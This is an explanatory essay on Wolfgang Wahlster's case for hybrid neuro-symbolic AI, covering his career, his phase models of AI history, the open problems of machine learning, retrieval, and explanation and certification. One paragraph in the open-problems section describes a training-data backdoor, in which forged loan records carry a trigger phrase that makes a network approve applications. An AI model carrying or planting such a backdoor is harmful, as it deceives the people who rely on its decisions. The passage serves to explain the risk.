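# Wolfgang Wahlster's case for hybrid AI

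## Wolfgang Wahlster and the two kinds of AI he wants to combine

Wolfgang Wahlster (born 1953) is a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1970s and led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for three decades. He argues that programs that only learn from data are too unreliable and too hard to explain for serious use, and that engineers should combine them with explicit knowledge and logical reasoning. This combination is usually called hybrid AI.

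Wahlster's argument concerns an old division in the field between symbolic AI and machine learning. In symbolic AI, researchers write down what people know as facts and rules, and a program draws conclusions from them. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples until its answers fit. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are a product of machine learning. Wahlster has been active long enough to see each approach dominate the field and then disappoint people.

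### Career

Wahlster studied computer science, physics and theoretical linguistics in Hamburg and took his doctorate there in 1981, according to a CV published by GDNÄ (2020), a German society of scientists and physicians. His subject was dialogue systems, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. He published his first results on them in 1975, as he recalls in Saarland University's *Wolfgang Wahlster awarded the Konrad Zuse Medal* (2025). DFKI's profile of him lists a Hamburg dialogue project, HAM-RPM, from 1978 to 1982, and the scientific direction of Verbmobil, a large project on speech-to-speech translation, from 1993 to 2000. His *Understanding computational dialogue understanding* (2023) reviews five decades of dialogue systems and explains why human-like understanding remains hard for them.

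This background explains much of his position. Someone who talks to an expert can ask "why?" and expect an answer, and his doctoral thesis already dealt with a program component that gives such answers. When he entered the Hall of Fame of German Research, acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, reported that he demanded the same of today's AI, saying that people must be able to question a computer's decisions and that the computer must explain them in dialogue.

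Wahlster took up the chair of artificial intelligence at Saarland University in 1982 and helped to found DFKI in 1988. According to DFKI (2019), he was its scientific director from the beginning and its chief executive from 1997 until 1 February 2019. He has advised the centre since. In September 2025 the German Informatics Society gave him the Konrad Zuse Medal, its highest award. He still speaks about AI, and in October 2026 the German science news service idw (2026) announced a video in which he surveys the history of AI research in Germany.

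DFKI is a public-private partnership with industrial companies among its shareholders, so its researchers often work on factories, business software and robots, and Wahlster thinks about AI with these uses in mind. Asked in February 2026 why symbolic AI was attracting attention again, he pointed to industrial data, such as spreadsheets, machine reports and measurements, which a program has to process logically (Knees, 2026, in *Linas Labor*, a column in the newspaper Handelsblatt). He also has a long professional stake in the kind of research he recommends, which doesn't make him wrong but could influence how he describes where the field is heading.

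### One loan application, decided two ways

A hypothetical bank wants a program to check whether loan applications meet its three rules. The applicant must be an adult and must not have defaulted on a loan in the past three years, and repayments must not exceed 35 per cent of the applicant's monthly net income.

In the symbolic version, a programmer writes these rules in a formal language and stores each application as a list of facts. A general procedure then applies the rules to the facts. Suppose an applicant is 34, has no defaults, earns 2,400 euros a month and would have to repay 900. The program divides 900 by 2,400, gets 37.5 per cent, and rejects the application. It can also print the rule and the two figures that led to the rejection, so the applicant can work out that a repayment of 840 euros would have passed. If the bank raises its limit to 40 per cent, an employee changes one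 number and every later decision follows the new limit exactly.

Problems start when an applicant fits none of the categories. Suppose a freelance photographer sends in bank statements and a letter explaining why the winter months look bad. Someone has to write a rule for working out her monthly income, then another for seasonal workers, then another for people on parental leave. Highnam (2019), testifying to the US Senate for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, named tax software as a success of this approach, but said that writing rules by hand takes so much time and money that it limits where anyone can use them. Tax law at least reaches the programmer as rules, unlike most of life. The extreme case is Cyc, a project in which the American researcher Douglas Lenat tried to give a computer common sense by entering it piece by piece (for example, that nobody can be in two places at once,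 or that one holds a coffee cup with the opening upwards). Knees reports that Lenat's team had entered 25 million rules by 2023.

For the machine-learning version the bank needs no rules, only records, say 50,000 old applications with the decision that a clerk made on each. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, its weights, compares its own output with the clerks' decisions, and shifts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. A very simple program of this sort might end up with the following formula:

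score = 6.5 − 0.2 × (repayment as a percentage of income) + 0.2 × (years in current job) − 2 × (recent defaults)

A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of approval. For someone two and a half years into a job and without defaults, the probability drops below one half when the repayment exceeds 35 per cent, so the formula matches the bank's limit rather well. But if the applicant with the 37.5 per cent repayment had held her job for ten years, her score would be 6.5 − 7.5 + 2 = 1, giving a probability of about 0.73, and the program would approve a loan that the rules forbid. This happens because people with long service tended to get their loans in the past, for whatever reason, so the fitting gave length of service its own weight. A larger network with more examples would come closer to the true limit, but the limit would still not be written anywhere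 in it.

Machine learning has the advantage when the bank wants to predict which applicants will repay. Nobody has a complete set of rules for that, and a program fitted to past repayments may find patterns that no loan officer has put into words. Machine learning also copes far better with the photographer's letter, because it can handle free text, speech and images. But because it learns from past examples, it copies whatever prejudice the old decisions contained, and when the bank changes a rule, the old examples illustrate the wrong policy. A person can still read the reasons off a formula with four numbers, but deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can involve billions. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) describe the difference between symbolic programs and neural networks as one of representation. A symbolic program gives each concept its own identifier,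 whereas a neural network typically spreads a concept such as income over a list of continuous values, so that no single weight represents it.

In a hybrid system for this bank, a neural network would read the photographer's papers and extract an income figure, and a rule program would apply the 35 per cent limit to it. The limit would then hold without exception, and the bank could see the reason for a rejection. But if the network misread the bank statement, the rule program would correctly apply the limit to the wrong income figure.

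acatech's *Hybrid AI* defines the term along these lines, as the combination of knowledge representation with machine learning, and adds a credo: people don't have to make a machine learn from data what they already know. Wahlster put the thought more vividly in a speech in Mainz in the spring of 2017. It makes no sense, said Wahlster (2017), in *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner*, to have a computer run physics experiments in order to rediscover Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, when one can simply put them into its knowledge base.

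The two kinds of AI overlap more than the bank example suggests. Some programs learn rules from examples and store them as logic, so they are both symbolic and learned. Garcez and Lamb complain that critics on both sides forget this. Wahlster avoids the problem by distinguishing symbolic methods, which rest on logic and algebra, from numerical ones, which rest on probability theory and calculus. He does so in an essay in *AI in Europe*, a collection from Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's expert network on AI. Hybrid AI is also called neuro-symbolic AI when its numerical part is a neural network.

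### Wahlster's four phases

In the Mainz speech, Wahlster divided the history of AI into four phases. Researchers first looked for a single universal method, a "general problem solver", which could handle puzzles, simple board games and easy mathematics. He regards that attempt as a failure because human intelligence does not reduce to one pattern of thought. Next came knowledge-based systems, which gave advice and made diagnoses in medicine, engineering and trade. They produced the boom of the 1980s, during which DFKI was founded. The cost of building the knowledge bases by hand and maintaining them limited these systems.

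What he called the "third era" began once the internet supplied data in bulk and researchers had learning methods that could use it. Speech recognition, image recognition and translation all gained much wider coverage. But he thought statistics over observations could hardly recover the knowledge humanity had accumulated over thousands of years. He therefore announced a fourth phase, already under way in 2017, that combines knowledge bases with learning from training data. He expected programs to build some of those knowledge bases by extracting information from texts, which would relieve the bottleneck that had held back the knowledge-based systems.

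In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a keynote for the German standards body DIN, Wahlster (2024) again listed four phases of AI but added dates: heuristic question answering (1970 to 1980), knowledge representation with semantic networks and rules (1980 to 1990), machine learning from mass data (1990 to 2010), and hybrid neuro-symbolic architectures (2010 to 2030). Question answering, the field in which Wahlster began, replaced the universal problem solver at the start of the list.

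The dates for the hybrid phase don't seem to describe what most researchers were doing. Deep learning broke through after 2010, as Wahlster acknowledged in Mainz, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. His 2024 chronology places both in the hybrid phase, although neither was at first a success for symbolic methods. The label makes more sense as a judgement about which systems of the period show how AI should develop.

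In his essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Wahlster also compares AI research to a pendulum. For fifty years, he writes, it has swung between symbolic and numerical extremes, each time because a few "AI prophets" raised expectations that their camp could not meet. He sees it moving back somewhat towards hybrids with a symbolic component, and cites Google's use of knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts) alongside neural networks in Gemini. He also reports a broad consensus among leading researchers that the best solutions are often hybrid, though this is his own assessment and he cites no survey. The pendulum doesn't fit well with his four phases, because a pendulum can swing away again. In Müller's *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*, Andreas Hotho, a data scientist in Würzburg, rejects the idea of a return and regards hybrid AI as something new, a view closer to Wahlster's phases than to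 his pendulum.

### Where the "third wave" comes from

Many advocates of hybrid AI call it the third wave, which is confusing because Wahlster calls it the fourth phase. The count of three comes from DARPA. *Powerful But Limited*, by its then director Prabhakar, lists handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation as the "three waves of AI technology (so far)", and DARPA (2017) presented the scheme to a wider public. In September 2018, DARPA announced a campaign of more than two billion dollars for the next wave (DARPA, 2018). *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018), a set of slides from the following month, summarizes the three waves as "describe", "recognize" and "explain".

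DARPA defined its third wave by what the systems should be able to do. Its *AI Next Campaign* describes systems that acquire new knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models", which does not require a symbolic component. Garcez and Lamb linked the label to symbolic methods in December 2020, when they subtitled their survey of neurosymbolic AI "The 3rd Wave". In Germany, Schmid, Tresp and colleagues (2020), including Kristian Kersting, also used the label in *Künstliche Intelligenz* for hybrid approaches that take up classical AI methods again, and they stressed explanation and partnership between people and machines. The *Method* page of CERTAIN, a research initiative on trusted AI, later used "hybrid AI" and "third wave" as synonyms.

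Wahlster does not use the label in the Mainz speech, the DIN keynote or the essay. He does refer to waves, but means other things by them. In the essay, the "new wave" is a turn to small language models in hybrid architectures. In *Was kann KI, was soll KI, was darf KI?* (Rückert and Wahlster), an interview from the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, he calls AI as a whole the second wave of digitalisation and hybrid systems the next generation of AI.

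The two counts fit together once one sees that DARPA puts everything before machine learning into a single wave:

| Wahlster, 2017 | Wahlster, 2024 | Highnam, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General problem solver | Heuristic question answering, 1970–1980 | Handcrafted knowledge, 1960s–1980s |
| Knowledge-based systems | Knowledge representation, 1980–1990 | Handcrafted knowledge, 1960s–1980s |
| Machine learning | Learning from mass data, 1990–2010 | Machine learning, 1990s–now |
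| Hybrid methods | Hybrid neuro-symbolic architectures, 2010–2030 | Contextual reasoning, emerging |

Wahlster's fourth phase and the third wave of Garcez and Lamb therefore refer to the same kind of system. DARPA's description is a looser match, because a purely learned model that reasoned in context and explained itself would meet it but not Wahlster's. The dates also differ. In 2018 Highnam described the machine learning wave as ongoing and the next wave as only emerging, while Wahlster dates the start of the hybrid phase to 2010.

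## Why Wahlster thinks learning from data is not enough, and how hybrid systems work

Wahlster accepts that learning from data works. In a joint interview he and Rückert gave for Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2020* (2020), he said that computers had become enormously better at recognising speech and images, and that neural networks already found caries on X-rays slightly more reliably than dentists. But he objected that purely statistical learning uses only data, whereas people combine what they learn from data with what they have read or studied. A dental student looks at many X-rays, but she has also heard lectures on anatomy and knows where caries can and cannot occur. A network trained only on labelled X-rays has to learn such facts from the images, and may fail to.

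The argument is strongest where data are scarce but knowledge is well established. A company that has just designed a turbine has no records of how it fails, and hopes to have few failures to record. But its engineers know how heat affects metal, and leaving that knowledge out would be a mistake.

In the interview Wahlster described this as the difference between model-free and model-based learning. Model-free learning fits a link between inputs and outputs without any prior account of how the thing works. Model-based learning starts from such an account and uses data to fill in what it leaves open. Take an electric motor that warms up after someone switches it on. A simple physical model gives its temperature after t minutes:

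temperature = air temperature + R × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Only two numbers are unknown, the final rise R and the time constant τ, which expresses how quickly the motor warms. A few readings from the first half hour may be enough to estimate them. If the room is at 20 degrees, R is 60 and τ is 30 minutes, the motor will reach about 79 degrees after two hours. A network fitted to the same few readings could match them perfectly and still predict almost anything for the second hour. The formula has its own weakness, because it ignores the dust that slowly clogs the fan. A hybrid system can keep the formula and let a network learn the difference between its predictions and the measurements. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, use the terms more narrowly. They call a method model-based if it predicts the effects of actions before choosing one.)

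Wahlster also wanted programs to acquire knowledge by asking human experts about the task. He expected the next generation of systems to draw conclusions from data and plan actions, instead of only analysing the data. Programs that plan and act are now common, but many developers build them around large language models, so part of what he wanted has come from large-scale learning from data.

### Six open problems

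In his 2024 keynote for DIN, Wahlster listed six open problems of machine learning as headings, without saying how explicit knowledge would help with each. Such knowledge helps with some of them far more than with others.

He began with overfitting, which happens when a program learns the accidents of its examples along with the pattern. Anyone can draw a curve that passes exactly through ten slightly inaccurate measurements, but between the points it may swing far outside anything the machine could do. Known laws narrow the choice of curves. An engineer can build them into the error that training reduces:

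total error = error on the examples + λ × violation of the known law

If ten litres of water a second flow into a forked pipe, ten must flow out. A network that predicts 6.5 litres for one branch and 4.5 for the other has a total of 11, so it is wrong by a litre even if nobody has measured either branch. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises this error. acatech classes such physics-informed learning as hybrid AI in the broader sense, and reserves the narrower sense for systems that combine machine learning with symbolic AI. But engineers have other ways to limit overfitting. They hold back some examples from training and stop when the errors on those examples begin to rise. Very large networks also often handle new cases well after fitting their training data almost perfectly. Overfitting alone is therefore a weak reason to build a hybrid system in 2026, unless data are scarce.

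Spurious correlations are harder to fix, because more data of the same kind won't remove them. Imagine that one hospital treats the worst cases of pneumonia and prints its name in the corner of its X-rays. A network can score well by reading the corner, and testing it on held-back X-rays from the same hospital won't reveal the problem. A doctor who saw the rule "name in the corner, therefore pneumonia" would reject it. acatech describes a system for diagnosing tumours that lets doctors check such rules. A neural network classifies the tissue in a scan, and a second program uses inductive logic programming, a way of deriving logical rules from examples, to learn how healthy and diseased tissue lie next to each other. Pathologists read the rules in ordinary language and mark any errors. This helps only if the rules capture what the network really does and the pathologists spot the errors. More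 varied data has made crude cases like the printed name easier to avoid, but in 2026 training still rewards any correlation that improves the score.

"Kein Löschlernen" (no unlearning) refers to the difficulty of deleting what a neural network has learned. If a customer asks a bank to erase her record, an employee can remove it from a database in seconds. But training a network on that record changes many weights slightly, as every other record does, and no weight contains her data alone. The reliable solution is to retrain the network without the record, which for a large language model costs far too much to repeat for every request. Developers can instead train a model to stop reproducing certain material, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone. A knowledge graph avoids this problem because its facts can be deleted individually. This is one of the best practical reasons to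 keep personal or changeable facts outside the network from the start, though doing so doesn't remove facts that a model has already learned from the web.

Networks explain themselves poorly for the same reason that deleting information from them is difficult, which is that they spread it over so many weights. In August 2026, *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke, 2026), an article based on a conversation with the DFKI researcher Rolf Drechsler, still described the decisions of such networks as barely traceable. A rule program can print the rules it applied, but in a hybrid system the printout covers only the symbolic part. The bank would see that a repayment broke the 35 per cent limit, but not why the network had read the photographer's income as 2,400 euros.

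Wahlster grouped together learning from small data sets, imitation (copying a task that someone demonstrates) and transfer (using what a program learned on one task for another). Rückert gave an example of the first from road traffic, where developers have millions of pictures of cars but few of construction vehicles. She suggested combining several kinds of sensor to catch the rare cases. Explicit knowledge can also reduce the need for examples, because a system does not have to estimate what it already contains. CERTAIN's *Neuro-Explicit Modeling* adds that explicit models can guide learning towards solutions that carry over to new cases. Bundy, Chater and Muggleton (2023), in *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’*, report that Muggleton's symbolic learning program DeepLog can construct relatively complex logic programs from a single example, by preferring hypotheses that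 are both specific and minimal. This method is much better suited to learning well-defined algorithms than to recognising construction vehicles.

This heading was already partly out of date in 2024. A large language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt because it was trained on so much related text. Its training data included much less measurement data from any one factory, so Wahlster's worry still applies there.

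His last heading was attacks, such as backdoors planted through the training data. A fraudster might add a few hundred forged files to the bank's old loan records, all marked as approved and ending with the same odd phrase. The trained network could then approve any application that contained the phrase and still pass every test that left it out. A separate rule program would still reject repayments above 35 per cent, even if the letter contained the phrase. But if the phrase made the network report a higher income, the rule would let the loan through. Attackers can plant false entries in a knowledge base too, but people can inspect those one at a time. Developers in 2026 still train large models on far more text than anyone can inspect, so attackers can still plant backdoors this way.

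### What to do about false statements

Wahlster devoted a slide to false statements by language models, and they have since become one of his main complaints. In February 2026 he told Knees that the results of large language models contain false statements and lack explainability. His answer was "Hybrid ist Trumpf!", roughly "hybrid is trumps".

Wahlster had already examined the limits of ChatGPT in his 2023 paper on dialogue systems, where he asked whether large language models are "super-parrots" or a milestone on the way to human-like understanding. "Parrot" is a common jibe in the field at programs that string likely words together without understanding them. According to Bundy and colleagues' summary of the paper, he also drew lessons from four decades of building dialogue systems. One is "no presentation without representation", meaning that a system should keep an explicit internal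 record of whatever it shows the user so that it can refer back to it. Another is the anticipation feedback loop, in which a system predicts how the user will understand a reply before giving it, and changes the reply if it would mislead.

Wahlster named satisfying the conversational maxims as one of the remaining challenges. These rules of cooperative talk include saying only what one has grounds to believe. Inventing a reference breaks that rule, even if the reference reads well. He returned to the idea of checking replies in his essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, where he argues that analysing the meaning of a planned output can prevent many of the errors that purely generative systems make.

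Ellie Pavlick, another contributor to the same journal issue, was less sure about the limits of language models. Bundy and colleagues report that she judged the charge that these models lack symbolic representations "not proven", because what the models learn internally may have a distinctly symbolic character. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* discusses a distinction that makes the parrot question more precise. Formal competence is command of grammar, vocabulary and the patterns of text, while functional competence is the use of language to get things done in the world. A model may have excellent formal competence but patchy functional competence. Wahlster's complaint about false statements concerns functional competence, and it stands whether or not networks contain something like symbols.

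On his 2024 slide, Wahlster's remedy is to connect the language model to outside sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program fetches relevant documents or facts and gives them to the model before it answers. The sources he lists are internet search for current information, facts extracted from Wikipedia, and a knowledge graph that a program learns and people check. He labels the Wikipedia material quality-checked, which overstates how well Wikipedia's less visited articles are checked. He also includes fine-tuning, which is extra training to adapt the model to its field.

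Consider a technician in a dairy who asks whether she may clean pump 7 with a new disinfectant. A language model on its own might reply that stainless steel pumps tolerate most disinfectants, which sounds sensible and misses the danger. With retrieval, a program first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then fetches the passages from the dairy's manuals whose numbers come closest. A web search finds the disinfectant's current data sheet, and an extraction program takes from it the fact that the product contains peracetic acid. The knowledge graph now holds these links:

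- pump 7 has seal S12
- seal S12 consists of nitrile rubber
- peracetic acid attacks nitrile rubber
- the new disinfectant contains peracetic acid

No single document contains the answer, but a query that follows the links finds it. The language model then only has to put the result into a sentence: "No, because the acid would damage the seal." The technician can check every link herself.

Human reviewers matter because programs also learn false links. If the night shift does the inspections, the repair reports will mention leaks and night shifts together, and a learning program may list night shifts as a cause of leaks. Wahlster wants people to delete such false causes from the graph, so human review also addresses the spurious correlations on his list.

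Retrieval can still fail. The search may fetch the manual of an older pump with a different seal, the graph may lack the link between seal and rubber, or the model may ignore the passages it receives and answer from its training. Retrieval should therefore help most when a good source contains the answer and the search can find it. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist in Bamberg who also contributed to the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection, describes RAG as a combination of language models with knowledge-based methods and says it can make their output more accurate and robust. Her description fits the graph query well, but when a program only supplies pages of text, the language model still does the reasoning, and nothing guarantees its conclusion. Wenke reports that Drechsler was still warning of invented books and scientific references in August 2026. A reader can detect an invented book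 by checking a library catalogue, but will find it much harder to catch a plausible misreading of a real one.

Wahlster's essay also proposes smaller models as a remedy. He argues that a small language model with a narrow field invents less, because large models become uncertain about facts when similar topics occur in very different fields. DFKI's *ai next* likewise recommends small, specialised models alongside hybrid AI, and points to their lower energy use. Wahlster accepts that large models remain the best choice for open questions across all fields. As evidence for small models, he cites the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters (adjustable numbers) and by his account beats many large language models on tests of general intelligence. But that system is a neural network that repeatedly refines its own answer and has no knowledge base, so it is evidence that small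 models can do well but provides little evidence about hybrid ones.

### Joining the two sides more tightly

In the dairy, the graph and the language model remain separate programs that exchange text. Engineers can also place one method inside the other. acatech's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It uses a search procedure to try out sequences of moves and a neural network to recognise promising patterns. Other systems use rules to catch a network's mistakes. In *Rule-Based Models Should Be the Backbone*, Müller interviews Muskaan Chopra, a doctoral researcher whose screening system for diabetic eye disease uses rules to pass uncertain cases to a clinician.

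A more complex example in acatech's brief is an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the paralysed arm of a stroke patient. A learned model uses brain and muscle signals to predict which movement the patient intends. Rules then check the prediction against the direction of the patient's gaze and the expected order of brain activity, muscle activity and gaze. The learned model receives the result as positive or negative feedback.

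DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues presented in 2018, shows exactly how such feedback can work. It has no connection with Wahlster, but it illustrates the neuro-symbolic combination he recommends. In one of its tasks, a program sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. A neural network reads the digits, and a logical rule defines addition. Suppose the network reads the first image as 1 with probability 0.9 or 7 with probability 0.1, and the second as 2 with probability 0.8 or 3 with probability 0.2. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair:

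| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The most probable sum is 3. Suppose the training data give the correct sum as 9, without naming the digits. The program had assigned 9 a probability of 0.08, the product of 0.1 for a 7 in the first image and 0.8 for a 2 in the second. Raising the first factor by 0.01 would add 0.008 to that product, while raising the second by 0.01 would add 0.001. Training therefore mainly shifts the reading of the first image towards 7, although nobody has told the network which digit that image shows.

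One such label can be ambiguous, since 4 and 5 also add up to 9. The ambiguity shrinks over thousands of pairs because only two zeros add up to 0 and only two nines add up to 18, and these cases help identify the digits in other pairs. A network without the addition rule would have to learn 19 different sums from pairs of pictures. It would then not work for longer numbers, whereas the digit reader can be used in any program that can carry.

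The loan system could learn in the same way. If a clerk corrected a wrong decision, the correction would pass back through the 35 per cent rule to the network that had misread the bank statement.

Combining the network and the rules more tightly takes more computing time and can still produce errors. Two digits allow 100 combinations, but ten digits allow ten billion. Better algorithms avoid checking them all, but exact calculation can still become very slow. The rule must also provide enough information for the network to identify each digit. If the labels showed only whether two digits were the same, the network could read every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1 and still get every answer right.

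### Costs that advocates admit

The designers of the digit program knew the rule for addition and where to put it. In most projects, developers start out knowing neither the rules they need nor where to put them. acatech concedes that hybrid systems are complex to build, that developers lack guidelines for combining the methods, and that a system built for one field often cannot be used in another. Computer scientists also need help from people who know the field, such as pathologists or pump technicians.

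The lack of benchmarks, which acatech also admits, is the most awkward of these problems for Wahlster's side. Advocates promise that hybrid systems need less data, are less biased and cope better with unfamiliar cases. Without shared tests, it is hard to tell how often they have these advantages over a purely learned system that cost as much to build. On cost, acatech's brief relies on a 2022 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that combined approaches will usually be cheaper for companies.

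Knowledge bases also remain expensive. In 2017 Wahlster hoped to cut that cost by having programs extract knowledge from texts, and language models can now do much of that work. But these models also produce false statements, so his design needs people to check the graph, and the time this takes could become the new bottleneck.

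## How he connects hybrid AI to explanation, certification and safety

Wahlster has another reason, besides accuracy, for wanting explicit knowledge in AI systems: people have to answer for the decisions that these systems propose. He has made parts of this argument in papers, interviews and forewords since 1980. Put together, it has five steps:

1. A person answers for the decision, so that person must be able to question the system. Wahlster states this.
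2. The system therefore needs an explanation component, a part that tells users in terms they understand why it proposes a decision. He states this too.
3. Explicit knowledge makes such explanations possible. He states this only in outline, and his early work supplies the details.
4. A system that explains itself is easier to test and certify. This is an inference from things he says separately.
5. Certificates reassure customers and protect manufacturers. He says certification matters to both, but attributes trust itself to explanation.

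### The explanation component of 1981

Wahlster had built such a component before he finished his doctorate. He published his thesis as *Natürlichsprachliche Argumentation in Dialogsystemen* (Wahlster, 1981). Price (1982), in *Review of "Natural Language Argumentation in Dialog Systems"*, gives its subtitle in English as "AI Methods for the Reconstruction and Explanation of Approximate Inferences". An approximate inference is a conclusion drawn from rules that hold only to some degree, such as "old cars are cheap".

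In 1980 Wahlster, in *Towards a Computational Model for the Semantics of Why-Questions*, described how the component worked. He had tested it in HAM-RPM, the Hamburg dialogue system, which conversed in colloquial German about small scenes such as street traffic or a hotel room. Each rule had a strength, a fact could be true to a degree, and several independent rules could support the same conclusion. Suppose "old cars are cheap" has a strength of 0.8 and a certain Mercedes counts as old to a degree of 0.75. The rule then gives "this car is cheap" a support of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Suppose a rule about cars in need of repair adds a support of 0.5. The medical program MYCIN, which Wahlster included in his comparison of explanation components, combined such values like this:

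0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

In one of the paper's sample dialogues, a user asks whether the Mercedes is cheap, and the program answers that it thinks so. When the user asks why, it says that the car needs repairs, and then that the rear axle is bent. The user asks "How come?" again, and the program replies, "That's just the way it is." If the user asks for other reasons, the program adds that the car is old and a bit rusty. It could also give a reason without being asked when its confidence in an answer fell below a threshold.

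Wahlster noticed that a repeated "why?" is ambiguous. The user may want to know why the car needs repairs, or why a bent axle means that it does. To answer the second question, the program could state its rule that a machine needs repairs when one of its parts does. If the user then questioned the rule, the program would need a theory or observations to support it.

These explanations are faithful, meaning they give the facts and rules that actually led to the answer. The program recorded its inferences and turned them into sentences. But the bent axle was already a stored fact, so the program did not have to recognise it in a photograph.

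Wahlster also quoted the researchers Stallman and Sussman, who wrote that programs with explanations are "more convincing when right and easier to debug when wrong". The point about debugging supports the link between explanation and testing, but the point about being convincing is less reassuring if a program can also be convincing when it is wrong.

### The reactor operator and the doctor

In a 2015 interview with the German IT magazine Computerwoche, Wahlster explained why people need such answers. He imagined a fault at a nuclear power station, where a learning system tells the control room to insert the control rods and shut the reactor down. The operator must be able to ask why. Wahlster said that an operator who does not understand the explanation at all should not carry out the proposal.

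The reactor is an odd example. A shutdown is usually the cautious option, and reactors have protection systems that start one automatically. An operator who refused because he could not follow the explanation might make an accident worse. Wahlster's rule makes better sense when the proposed action is dangerous, as in his other example, where IBM's Watson system advises a doctor to perform a risky operation.

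Wahlster said Watson should behave like a colleague and give reasons a doctor can understand, instead of pointing to ten million data points. The doctor is liable if the treatment harms the patient, and Wahlster argued that Watson is no more an excuse than a textbook that gives the wrong dose because of a misprint.

However, he set a modest standard for the explanation, less strict than the one HAM-RPM had met on much easier subjects. He conceded that nobody can follow in detail how a complex learning method works through terabytes of training data, and asked that the explanation component at least make the system's proposals plausible and answer critical questions in real time. An explanation can be plausible without giving the system's actual reasons. Watson might recommend the operation because of a quirk in its data and then present a respectable medical argument for it, which would make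 the doctor more likely to accept the mistake.

In the interview he asked for explanation components in self-learning systems but did not say that the systems had to contain explicit knowledge. He came closer to saying so in February 2026, when he proposed hybrid AI as the remedy for language models' poor ability to explain themselves. *Responsible AI in the Automotive Industry* (2024), a white paper by DFKI and the consultancy Accenture, makes the connection more directly, though not in Wahlster's words. It describes deep learning as not yet trustworthy enough for highly critical uses such as autonomous driving, and calls for hybrid systems to justify their decisions with symbolic arguments.

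Wahlster also told Computerwoche about a way to gain confidence without any explanation. Large programs almost always contain errors, he said, but researchers had developed powerful deduction systems that can prove small, safety-critical modules free of programming errors. In this process, called formal verification, an engineer writes down what the module must do, and the deduction system checks mathematically that the code does it for every possible input.

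Suppose a programmer writes the bank's income rule as "approve if repayment divided by income is at most 0.35". The code passes a thousand tests with ordinary customers. Then a photographer with a monthly income of −200 euros applies for a loan with a monthly repayment of 900 euros. Dividing 900 by −200 gives −4.5, which is below 0.35, so the program approves the loan. A deduction system would find this case because the proof that the code is correct would fail for negative incomes. Recent computer-checked proofs in mathematics suggest that such methods could work on more than small modules.

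### The standardization roadmap and the risk pyramid

Certification needs a published standard and a way of testing against it, and Wahlster helped to plan both for AI in Germany. He chaired the steering group for the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which DIN and its electrotechnical partner DKE prepared for the federal government with some 300 experts. He and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, are listed as publishers of both that edition and the next.

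In their 2020 foreword, the two men write that the roadmap calls for all AI systems to explain themselves, to be robust and resilient, and to respect European values such as privacy. They also admit that researchers still have to develop the quality metrics and test profiles for certification. The roadmap's summary states that AI lacks reliable quality criteria and test procedures, and recommends a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop reproducible tests of properties such as reliability and functional safety. A German summary, DIN and DKE's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, adds that AI in transport must be explainable and open to validation, so that people can trace its decisions on the road.

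More than 570 experts worked on the second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The first of its central recommendations is to develop and validate a certification programme for trustworthy AI. The roadmap also recommends specifications for medical systems that keep learning in use. These are hard to certify because their behaviour may change after they pass the test. A hybrid design could help if the certified rules stayed fixed and only the network learned, but testers would still have to assess the network.

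Wahlster's forewords and the central recommendations of both editions include requirements for properties such as explainability and robustness, but none for hybrid AI. A purely learned system could also meet these requirements if it passed the tests. His work on standards therefore supports his demand for explanation more than his preference for hybrid AI.

The second edition's summary also links testing and explanation in the opposite direction, stating that reliable criteria and reproducible tests contribute to explainability and traceability, which in turn build trust. Both directions make sense, since buyers can learn from test results how a system behaves, and an explanation can help a tester find out why it failed. But certification does not always depend on explanation. Regulators approve some medicines because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.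 They could treat an AI system the same way if the test cases resembled its later use closely enough.

In their interview for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Rückert and Wahlster were asked how certification could help convince the public. Wahlster replied that only self-explaining systems could win people's trust, and that the training data must also be free of errors and prejudice. He saw certification as having a more commercial purpose, because stricter product liability makes manufacturers want protection against claims, and whoever sets the standards will later dominate the market. He added that civil society also demands certificates for risky products.

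He did not want certificates for everything. It would make no sense, he said, to certify every chatbot that recommends recipes, and regulating such harmless uses would hold back innovation. He placed them at the bottom of a risk pyramid. At the top he put prohibited uses, such as stimulating someone's brain to make them act against their will, and he called weapons that select their own victims unethical. In his 2024 slides, Wahlster showed a more detailed pyramid, which matches one that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed in 2019:

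| Potential for harm | Measures on the slide |
|---|---|
| None or little | No special measures |
| Some | Transparency duties, published risk assessments, audits and checks after release |
| Regular or clear | In addition, for example, approval before release |
| Considerable | In addition, for example, a live connection for continuous supervision |
| Unacceptable | A full or partial ban |

The pyramid sorts applications by the harm they could do, regardless of the technology they contain. This works well for a system with one task, but less well for a recipe chatbot built on a general language model. Users can also ask the chatbot about medicines or explosives, so its risk depends on what else it can do.

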